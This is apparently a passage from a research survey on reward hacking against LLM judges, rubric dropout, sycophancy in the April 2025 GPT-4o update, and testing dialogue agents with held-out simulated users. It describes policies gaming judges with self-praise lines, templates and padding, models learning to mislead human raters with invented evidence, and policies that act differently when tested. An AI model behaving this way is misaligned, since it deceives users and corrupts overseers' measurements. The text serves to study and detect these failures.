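Much of the training on open-ended tasks now uses a judge's score as the reward. The judge is a language model that grades each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria usually written for that prompt. Developers can read the criteria and don't have to train a reward model on preference pairs. But the judge's score is still a proxy for quality, and a policy can learn to raise it without giving better answers.

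### How a judge's biases enter the reward

A rubric for the panicking presenter might have three criteria: the reply acknowledges the user's anxiety (weight 2), suggests one practice run with a time limit (weight 5), and names one or two points to get across (weight 3). The judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k=1$) or not ($s_k=0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

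$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A sympathetic reply that adds only "practise tonight" should score 0.2. If the judge counts "practise tonight" as a timed practice run, the reply scores 0.7, more than the 0.5 given to a sympathetic reply that names two good points. Training then makes the vague reply more likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a compound criterion, as in the example. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unstated or only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point. The weaker of two training judges made about seven times as many of these errors as the other, but the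 three types occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

Other biases affect the score of the whole response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model the judge's score as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, a flattering or confident tone, and claims that the response has met the criteria. If the line "This plan covers everything you asked for" adds 0.1 to any reply, the policy will learn to write it for every user, and new prompts graded by the same judge won't expose the bias.

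### Grading with two judges

As with learned reward models, a second scorer can reveal the problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The second judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company. It costs about 20 times as much, so they used it only for periodic tests. Every 20 training steps, they did the following:

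1. The current policy answered a shifted test set. Medical policies answered 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, which has rubrics written by physicians. Science policies answered research questions from ResearchQA, and the reported scores cover the 368 that were absent from the training data.
2. Both judges graded the same responses against the full rubrics.
3. The researchers recorded the four quantities in the table and compared their curves over the whole run.

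| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Gold score | The share of the rubric that the stronger judge accepts |
| Gap | The training judge's score minus the gold score |
| Overclaim | The share of criteria that only the training judge accepts |
| Training reward | The training judge's full-rubric score on training prompts |

The training reward is useful for testing remedies because a remedy could shrink the gap just by slowing all learning, which would also lower the training reward.

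If all criteria have equal weight, the gap equals the overclaim minus the share of criteria that only the stronger judge accepts. That share was at most 3.1% when Yang and colleagues examined responses from step 600, so nearly all of the gap came from the training judge giving too much credit.

On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Neither decline showed in the training reward, which averaged 98.0% on medical prompts and 94.8% on science prompts over the last 200 steps.

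### Could a biased judge produce the same curves?

The stronger judge has biases too, so Yang and colleagues interpret only the direction of the two curves, not the size of the gap between them. Let $Q(t)$ be the true quality of the responses at step $t$. If each judge has a fixed bias, the training judge's score is $P(t)=Q(t)+c_P$ and the gold score is $G(t)=Q(t)+c_G$. The difference between the scores is then $c_P-c_G$ at every step, so one curve can't rise while the other falls.

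A widening gap between the training judge's score and the gold score is weaker evidence of hacking. For example, a strict gold judge might miss half of the criteria that responses meet, while the training judge makes no errors. If the share of criteria that responses meet rises from 40% to 60%, the training judge's score rises from 40 to 60 and the gold score from 20 to 30. The gap grows by 10 points without any hacking.

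The argument fails when a judge's bias depends on something that training changes. Let $F(t)$ be the share of responses with some feature, such as a bulleted summary, and let $b_P$ and $b_G$ be the points that each judge adds for it. Then

$$P(t)-G(t)=(b_P-b_G)\,F(t).$$

The curves now separate whenever the feature becomes more common and the judges score it differently, whichever judge is wrong. In the invented cases below, the share of responses with a summary rises from 0% to 80%, and the training judge adds 20 points for a summary.

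| Gold judge's treatment of summaries | Change in quality | Change in training judge's score | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | −8 | +8 | −8 |
| Subtracts 15 points | +4 | +20 | −8 |
| Adds 20 points | −8 | +8 | +8 |

The first two cases both look like reward hacking, but the answers improved in the second. In the third, the answers got worse even though the judges all scored them as better.

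Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the curves could also diverge because the gold judge's errors change with the policy, so they read the responses as well. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. This makes a real decline in quality much more likely than a gold judge that wrongly penalizes formatting. A more direct test would be to have people grade early and late responses without knowing which were which, because a judge whose scores match human grades on early responses may not match them on late ones.

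### Adding a known bias on purpose

Wang and colleagues created a bias of this kind deliberately, so that they would know exactly what the policy was exploiting. One judge graded each response against the rubric. A second detected a chosen feature, and the reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

with $b=1$ if the feature was present and 0 otherwise. The bonus never changes, but its average contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.45 if the feature spreads from 2% of responses to 90%.

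They trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and on the constraint-following instructions that Peng and colleagues built. Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the clean score levelled off or fell. The researchers marked the start of hacking as the step when both the gap between the scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

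| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Policies found a feature sooner when it already tended to accompany good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. Three runs per dataset are too few to establish a rule, but the late starts mean that a developer who checked the self-praise runs at step 400 would have found nothing wrong.

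Hacking also damaged the policies' abilities. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark in which a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may have rewarded the same habits as the training did.

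### What a better judge can fix

The obvious remedy is to train against a more accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against each of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel of three stronger judges on about 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

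With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and had no upward trend. Some of the rise with the weaker judge could occur without any new exploitation. For example, if the judge makes 64 errors in each interval and correct new acceptances drop from 100 to 34 as real progress slows, the share rises from 39% to 65%. The policy's score on the full HealthBench benchmark is better evidence. Under the weaker judge, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the stronger judge it was still rising at the end.

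Accuracy measured before training is not enough to choose a judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against held-out expert labels on a sample of about 100 rewritten search queries. As with reward models, such a check can reveal a bad scorer but not exploits the policy has not yet found. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model that checked mathematical answers did well on fixed tests, but after about 450 training iterations its rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed.

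As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which keeps the weak judge but removes a random part of each rubric at every step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A template that satisfies "well organised" gets no credit for doing so on steps when that criterion is missing, so the policy can't rely on the template. The table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peaks.

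| Training | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Overclaim | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't run the stronger judge often enough to find the peak.

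The medical gains are also uncertain because most settings had only one training run. For the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, dropping half the criteria appeared to raise the later gold score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting scored 23.1.

### When both judges use the same flawed rubric

If both judges grade against the same rubric, neither will penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this using the medical policy trained against the stronger judge. Their panel compared it with its starting model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without them.

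On scales from 1 to 7, training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics probably caused this, because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, and under 9% to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

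Judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is hard to dismiss as a standard bias. But asking them to rate conciseness may have drawn their attention to length. The researchers also didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, which would show whether the rubric's weights caused the decline. These results give developers a reason to have some held-out graders work without the training rubric.

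### Human raters can share the weakness

People also tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers, so a policy that exploits a reward model trained on their choices may mislead new raters too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The reward came from a reward model trained either on votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots) or on human ratings of such arguments. In the second task, the policy wrote programs. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The policy earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest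 tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters had not become careless. They were paid more for correct decisions, used the full three minutes on passages, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the starting model's. The trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

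These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the reward models for the passage task never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model therefore had little basis for rewarding correct answers, and the policy had little chance of learning to give them. Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared.

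They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy. They found that the newer model didn't hack the reward even when they cut the passages again, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the hacking. Wen and colleagues' experiment is still good evidence that people can miss the failure once it occurs, but it doesn't establish how often a well-built training process would cause it.

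Hiring different raters therefore isn't enough if they work under the same limits. The correct answers for the passage task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, and those answers were a better gold standard largely because of the extra time. For advice to an anxious presenter, it might help to ask users again after the presentation, when they know whether the advice worked.

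### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April 2025, that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

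Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed.

Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the A/B test results.

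The A/B test used new conversations with real users, so it did hold out some data. But the measures OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to the reward. If users favored agreement in the ratings used for training, those in the test probably will too.

A targeted test could have measured flattery without asking users what they liked. For example, testers could give the model the same weak presentation twice, describing it once as their own work and once as a colleague's, and compare the assessments. A large difference would indicate flattery even if users liked the replies. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results looked good.

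### Warning signs without a second scorer

Developers can also look for signs of hacking in the responses themselves, which takes almost no extra work. The simplest sign is a sharp increase or decrease in length. Answers grew much longer in the rubric experiments, but they shrank to a few required words when Goldstein and colleagues trained on IFTrain's checkable constraints. A change in length doesn't prove hacking, because a longer answer may contain useful detail and a shorter one may have lost only padding.

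Repeated phrases are a more specific sign. A developer can list the phrases that have become much more common since the start of training, then check whether they appear across unrelated prompts and mostly in high-scoring responses. This would quickly turn up phrases like "This plan covers everything you asked for", but it would also turn up sensible habits, such as telling users with chest pain to call an ambulance, so someone has to read the responses to tell the two apart.

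Wang and colleagues automated this kind of reading with a language model agent that compares responses and scores from early and late in training. Without access to the clean scores, it located the start of hacking in all six runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

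A rise in KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy has got better or worse, and a policy may learn to exploit the judge with only a small rise. If the starting model ends 1% of its replies with a line of self-praise and the trained policy ends all of them that way, the change adds only $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats of KL, however many points the judge awards for the line.

Loss of diversity is ambiguous in the same way. In Yang and colleagues' science runs, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with dropout. But Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety even as it improved results on held-out inputs.

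A newer sign uses the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses $y$ to each prompt, and calculate the average per token of

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric}).$$

The average is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write with the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the average correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the average stopped improving midway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end.

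It can't detect a flaw in the rubric, though. In the medical run with the stronger judge, it kept improving until the last checkpoint, but when the panel judged without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model's answers to that checkpoint's.

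## Testing dialogue agents with users they were not trained on

When a policy trains on whole conversations, each of its replies affects what the user writes next. Developers usually can't afford to have people take part in every training conversation, so they use a simulated user instead. The simulated user's habits become part of the environment, and the policy can fit them just as it can fit a set of prompts or a judge.

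Suppose the simulated presenter answers every question patiently and never leaves. The policy may learn to open with six questions about the talk, because the answers improve its later advice and the judge scores the finished conversation. If developers change the goal to a wedding speech or a job interview but keep the same simulated user, this habit will still earn a high score, even though a real person who is panicking might close the window at the third question.

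### Reading a matrix of training and test users

To look for such habits, developers can train policies separately with each of several simulated users and then test every policy with every user. The results form a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the average score of policies trained with user $i$ and tested with user $j$. The diagonal entries are the scores of policies tested with the same user they were trained with.

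Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues (2022), in *ConvLab-3*, give a small example from task-oriented dialogue, in which a system helps someone complete a task such as booking a hotel. The system's policy is often a small model that chooses the next action, such as asking for a price range, and a separate component puts the action into words. Of the three simulated users, one follows handwritten rules. The other two, TUS and GenTUS, are neural networks. TUS chooses the user's actions, and GenTUS also writes the sentences. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

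| Trained with | Tested with rule-based user | Tested with TUS | Tested with GenTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 93 | 71 | 56 |
| TUS | 87 | 79 | 59 |
| GenTUS | 89 | 86 | 63 |

Comparisons along a row are misleading because some users are harder to help than others. The policy in the first row scores 37 points lower with GenTUS than with the rule-based user, but even the policy trained with GenTUS completes only 63% of GenTUS's tasks. The policy in the last row does better with both unfamiliar users than with the user it was trained with.

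Comparisons down a column keep the test user fixed. The cost of having trained with user $i$ instead of user $j$ is

$$M_{jj}-M_{ij}.$$

For the rule-based policy tested with GenTUS, the loss from training with a different simulator is 7 points. A policy can also gain from training with a different simulator. When tested with TUS, the policy trained with GenTUS scores 7 points higher than the one trained with TUS, so GenTUS was the better simulator to train with for both tests.

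### Policies trained with rule-based and learned users

*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) traces this design, called cross-model evaluation, to a 2005 paper by Schatzmann, Stuttle, Weilhammer and Young. According to Kreyssig and colleagues, that paper showed that a policy trained with a good simulated user still performs well with poor ones. If the test users differ from one another, a policy that does well in every column is therefore a sign that its training user was varied and realistic. Few researchers adopted the method. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) lists ten earlier papers on simulated users, and only three of them used it.

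Kreyssig and colleagues compared two simulated users looking for a restaurant. The rule-based one keeps a list of what it still has to say or ask, and outputs it in coded form. The other, a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues between people and a restaurant system, writes sentences. The researchers trained five policies with each user, using different random seeds, and tested each policy in 1,000 dialogues with each user. A policy earned 20 points for a successful dialogue and lost 1 for every turn. The table gives the average percentage of successful dialogues.

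| Trained with | Training dialogues | Tested with rule-based user | Tested with neural user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 1,000 | 98.4 | 42.3 |
| Rule-based user | 4,000 | 99.5 | 45.5 |
| Neural user | 1,000 | 97.3 | 95.4 |
| Neural user | 4,000 | 94.0 | 96.6 |

Policies trained and tested with the rule-based user had a 99.5% success rate, so a developer who tested policies only with their own training users would have preferred to train with the rule-based user. But when tested with the neural user after 4,000 dialogues, these policies were 51 points behind those trained with the neural user. Policies trained with the neural user were only 5.5 points behind when tested with the rule-based user. Part of the 51-point gap may have come from language. A parser had to convert the neural user's sentences into coded form, and policies trained with the rule-based user may not have learned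 to recover from the parser's mistakes.

Longer training with the neural user lowered success with the rule-based one from 97.3% to 94.0%, while success with the neural user rose. The decline occurred with all five seeds. It resembles over-optimisation against a reward model, and developers can look for it similarly, by testing checkpoints with a second user during training.

Kreyssig and colleagues also tested four of the policies with people, in 250 dialogues each. From each training group, they chose the policy that had done best with the neural user and the one that had done best with the rule-based user.

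| Trained with | Chosen for its success with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural user | Neural user | 91.8 |
| Neural user | Rule-based user | 93.4 |
| Rule-based user | Neural user | 90.0 |
| Rule-based user | Rule-based user | 88.5 |

The policies trained with the neural user did better with people, as the matrix suggested, but by much less. The two policies chosen for their success with the neural user scored 98.0% and 71.5% with it, a gap of 26.5 points that shrank to 1.8 with people. One reason may be that all the people had achievable goals, while the simulated users sometimes wanted restaurants that did not exist. In both training groups, the policy chosen for its success with the simulated user it was not trained with did better with people. Those differences are only about 1.5 points, well within sampling error, so they are weak evidence for choosing checkpoints this way.

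Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, extended the matrix of training and test users to six simulated users. Three chose their actions by rules, and the other three learned to choose them from human dialogues. They worded their messages using templates, sentences retrieved from real users, or a neural text generator. Each of the six policies trained with these simulators also talked to 100 crowd workers, who reported whether it had solved their task, with half credit for a partial solution.

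| Training user: choice of action, wording | Success with training user | Average over all six users | Solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Rules, generated text | 95.0 | 88.2 | 90.4 |
| Learned, templates | 99.0 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5 | 57.3 | 82.3 |
| Learned, generated text | 77.0 | 46.1 | 60.7 |

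The average over all six users correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.86) than success with the training user did (0.68). Without the weakest policy, in the last row, the correlations are 0.80 and −0.76, so choosing among the other five by success with the training user would have favoured policies that people found less helpful. Six policies are too few for precise estimates, but the policy that did best with people also had the highest average, and it did not have the highest score with its own training user.

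Training with the rule-based users worked better here, whereas training with the learned user worked better in Kreyssig and colleagues' experiment. Shi and colleagues found that their learned users mostly followed common paths through the data and less often asked whether there was "anything else", so policies trained with them had little practice with that request. A simulated user's range of behaviour therefore probably matters more than whether it comes from rules or data.

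### New goals, domains and databases

A test with a new user can still repeat tasks from training. In MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 conversations between people, with one playing the system, each user's goal combines constraints with requests. For example, one user wants a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of the city, then a table for five at 12:15 on Monday and a reference number, and the system searches a database for the restaurant. A benchmark can therefore hold out goals, domains such as hotels or restaurants, and database records separately.

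| Held out | Example of a test | Shortcut that it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A combination of constraints and requests absent from training | The policy learned a fixed sequence of steps for each familiar combination |
| Domain | Hotel bookings after training on restaurants | The policy asks questions that suit only restaurants |
| Database | Restaurants in another city | The policy remembers which restaurants exist and doesn't look them up |
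| User | A customer who changes the date halfway through | The policy relies on users who state everything once and stick to it |

Drawing new goals at random does not guarantee that they are new. Kreyssig and colleagues' program included a food type, an area and a price range with probabilities of 0.66, 0.62 and 0.58, and redrew any goal with no constraints. About a quarter of the goals therefore had all three constraints. With an invented list of 20 food types, five areas and three price ranges, there are 300 such combinations. After 4,000 training dialogues, the chance that a particular one had already come up would be

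$$1-\Big(1-\frac{0.25}{300}\Big)^{4000}\approx 96\%.$$

Developers can avoid this by dividing the list of combinations before training begins. Holding out exact values matters less for a system that replaces "Italian" with a general food marker before passing the input to the policy, because the policy then handles all food types the same way. A language model receives the word itself and could learn to respond differently depending on the food.

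A new database can also make the goals easier or harder. If a city has no Eritrean restaurant in the south, a user who wants one there has to change the goal, which makes the conversation longer. Developers should therefore compare policies using the same goals and the same database.

Skills can transfer unevenly to a new domain or dataset. Zhu and colleagues trained a complete dialogue system, SOLOIST, on other task-oriented datasets before fine-tuning it on just 1% of MultiWOZ. The earlier training raised its combined score for completing tasks and wording replies from 19.8 to 42.2. When they fine-tuned it on all of MultiWOZ, the earlier training raised the score only from 67.0 to 71.4. But a separate policy they trained on one of the other datasets started no better on MultiWOZ than an untrained policy. SOLOIST's gains came from supervised learning on recorded dialogues, so they don't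 establish that decisions learned by reinforcement learning will transfer as well.

In tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark, an agent uses tools while it talks to a customer played by a language model with written instructions. Developers could train an agent on shopping tasks and test it on flight bookings, with new tools and a new database. But if the same model played the customer both times, the split would not show whether the agent had adapted to that model's way of talking.

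### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

In a direct test of how the simulated user affects an assistant, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small language model with different users. They kept the starting model, the judges, the rubric and the training algorithm the same. The assistants started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, and each trained with one of four users, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model:

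- The basic role-player writes every user message from a short summary of what the user wants.
- The role-player with real openings starts from a real person's first message and writes the rest.
- The role-player with personas also starts from a real message, but it may have instructions to be impatient, go off topic or make typing errors.
- The tuned user starts from a real message too, but it learned to continue conversations by fine-tuning on what people wrote in WildChat.

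The conversations had up to five user messages. Two judges scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant's reward was the average of their scores. The judges saw the summary of what the user wanted, while the assistant had to work it out from the conversation. Suh and colleagues split WildChat by user, using coded IP addresses to tell people apart.

They also built a second tuned user only for testing. They trained it on a later WildChat collection, which covered different assistants and a different period, after removing any conversations that were also in the first collection. The table gives average scores on held-out intents, rescaled to 100.

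| Trained with | Basic role-player | Role-player, real openings | Role-player, personas | Tuned user | Second tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player, real openings | 87.6 | 86.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-player, personas | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Tuned user | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

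The four trained assistants scored within 1.1 points of one another with the basic role-player, so a developer who tested only with that user could barely have told them apart. With the second tuned user, their scores ranged from 73.0 to 82.8. The assistant trained with the tuned user scored highest in every column, including those for the three role-players it was not trained with.

Suh and colleagues compared this assistant with the one trained with real openings and a role-player. The gap between the two assistants grew as conversations went on with the tuned user, but stayed roughly constant with the role-player, whose follow-up messages were cooperative and well organised.

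The second tuned user has the same underlying model and training recipe as the first, and its conversations come from the same website, so the two are not fully independent. The matrix holds out the user, but its scores still come from the judges used in training.

For that reason, Suh and colleagues used three different judges on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations. Each assistant wrote the last reply of a conversation, and the judges checked it against a list of criteria. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The figure was 59.9% for the assistant trained with real openings, 61.3% for the one trained with personas, and 68.4% for the one trained with the tuned user. The tuned user's advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing,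 and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

### Comparing the results with people's choices

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time. The study included the untrained assistant, the one trained with the basic role-player and the one trained with the tuned user. At least 90 people judged each pair. The table compares their choices with the results of the automated tests.

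| Comparison | Score difference with second tuned user | WildBench win rate | Win rate with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player over no training | +11.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Tuned user over no training | +21.7 | 68.4% | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| Tuned user over basic role-player | +9.8 | 63.9% | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

The assistant trained with the tuned user did best in all three tests. But in conversations with the second tuned user, the assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people did not clearly prefer it. The training judges may have rewarded features that people did not value, and the human study covered only writing. In this experiment, testing with an unfamiliar simulated user was useful for choosing between the two trained assistants but misleading about whether training with the basic role-player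 had helped at all.

We also can't tell from the human study how much of the tuned user's advantage came from its later messages. The tuned user's conversations began with real first messages, while the basic role-player invented its own. On WildBench, adding real openings was enough to improve the role-player's assistant. A study with the other two role-players would better separate the effects of first and later messages. Both assistants also continued each turn from the reply the participant had chosen, so the study may have missed differences that build up when an assistant controls its own side of the whole conversation.

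Suh and colleagues trained each assistant once, so the confidence intervals reflect variation among participants and conversations but not among training runs. Results can vary greatly between runs. In Kreyssig and colleagues' experiment, the five policies trained with the rule-based user averaged 45.5% with the neural user, but the best reached 71.5%.

The assistants were also very small. A much larger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users, in which case training with a realistic simulated user would help it less. A 1.5-billion-parameter version gave similar results on WildBench, with a win rate over the starting model of 67.0% when trained with the tuned user and 54.9% when trained with the basic role-player. People tested only the 3-billion-parameter assistants, and all the conversations were in English.

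Developers may be able to get some of these gains without a simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to real conversation histories. On WildBench, it was about as good as the one trained with the tuned user, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench uses the same single-reply format, which probably favoured this assistant. In full conversations with the five simulated users, it scored 0.9 to 2.2 points lower than the one trained with the tuned user. Without a human comparison, it is unclear whether users would notice the difference.

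### Making simulated users more realistic

A more capable language model does not necessarily play a more realistic user. When Suh and colleagues switched their persona role-player to newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with it did not improve significantly. By contrast, increasing the tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised its assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained model from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues that compared simulated users with real ones and also found that stronger instruction-tuned models don't necessarily imitate users more faithfully. That study collected conversations between people and agents on tasks like those in tau-bench. Such data could help developers build better simulated customers. WildChat can't easily provide it because its conversations are open-ended and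 don't involve long instructions or tools.

The role-players almost never ended a conversation, while the tuned user usually stopped when a real person would have. This matters for the presenter example, because a policy can't learn that too many questions drive people away if its training user never leaves. Some other measures of realism, such as average word length and capitalisation, had no clear relation to how good the resulting assistants were.

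Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulated user to write messages that a judge could not distinguish from a real person's. For testing, they held out two entire Reddit forums and 128 people from a chat dataset, and used a different judge. They also showed 360 participants pairs of one real and one simulated message and asked them to pick the real one. In the chat test, participants picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had only been fine-tuned on real messages. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 41%.

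The simulated user may have reached a rate above 50% by learning what people expect a human message to look like, so the rate doesn't show that it was more realistic than a person. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their training judge, so they capped the reward to stop the model from earning more by seeming "more human" than the real user. They did not train assistants with the simulated user, so it isn't known whether its greater realism would lead to better assistants.

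Like a reward model, a simulated user can become less accurate as the policy changes, because it learned how people respond to older assistants. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each training conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, which gives errors less time to build up. But a policy trained this way may not learn to ask an early question whose answer becomes useful only much later. They also suggest retraining the simulated user on new conversations between people and the latest policy, which would require some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

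## What can make a held-out score wrong

The tests described so far all require held-out material that is new to the model. If the training data includes test prompts, the score will probably be too high. A score can also be misleading if developers picked the checkpoint that happened to do best on the test, if they used too few prompts, or if the policy distinguishes the test from ordinary use and behaves differently in it.

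### Searching for leaked prompts

Developers can search the training data for test prompts in three ways. Exact matching finds identical text, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. N-gram matching finds any run of $n$ words, such as eight, that two prompts share. Embedding matching compares the prompts' meaning vectors by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two prompts have nearly the same meaning:

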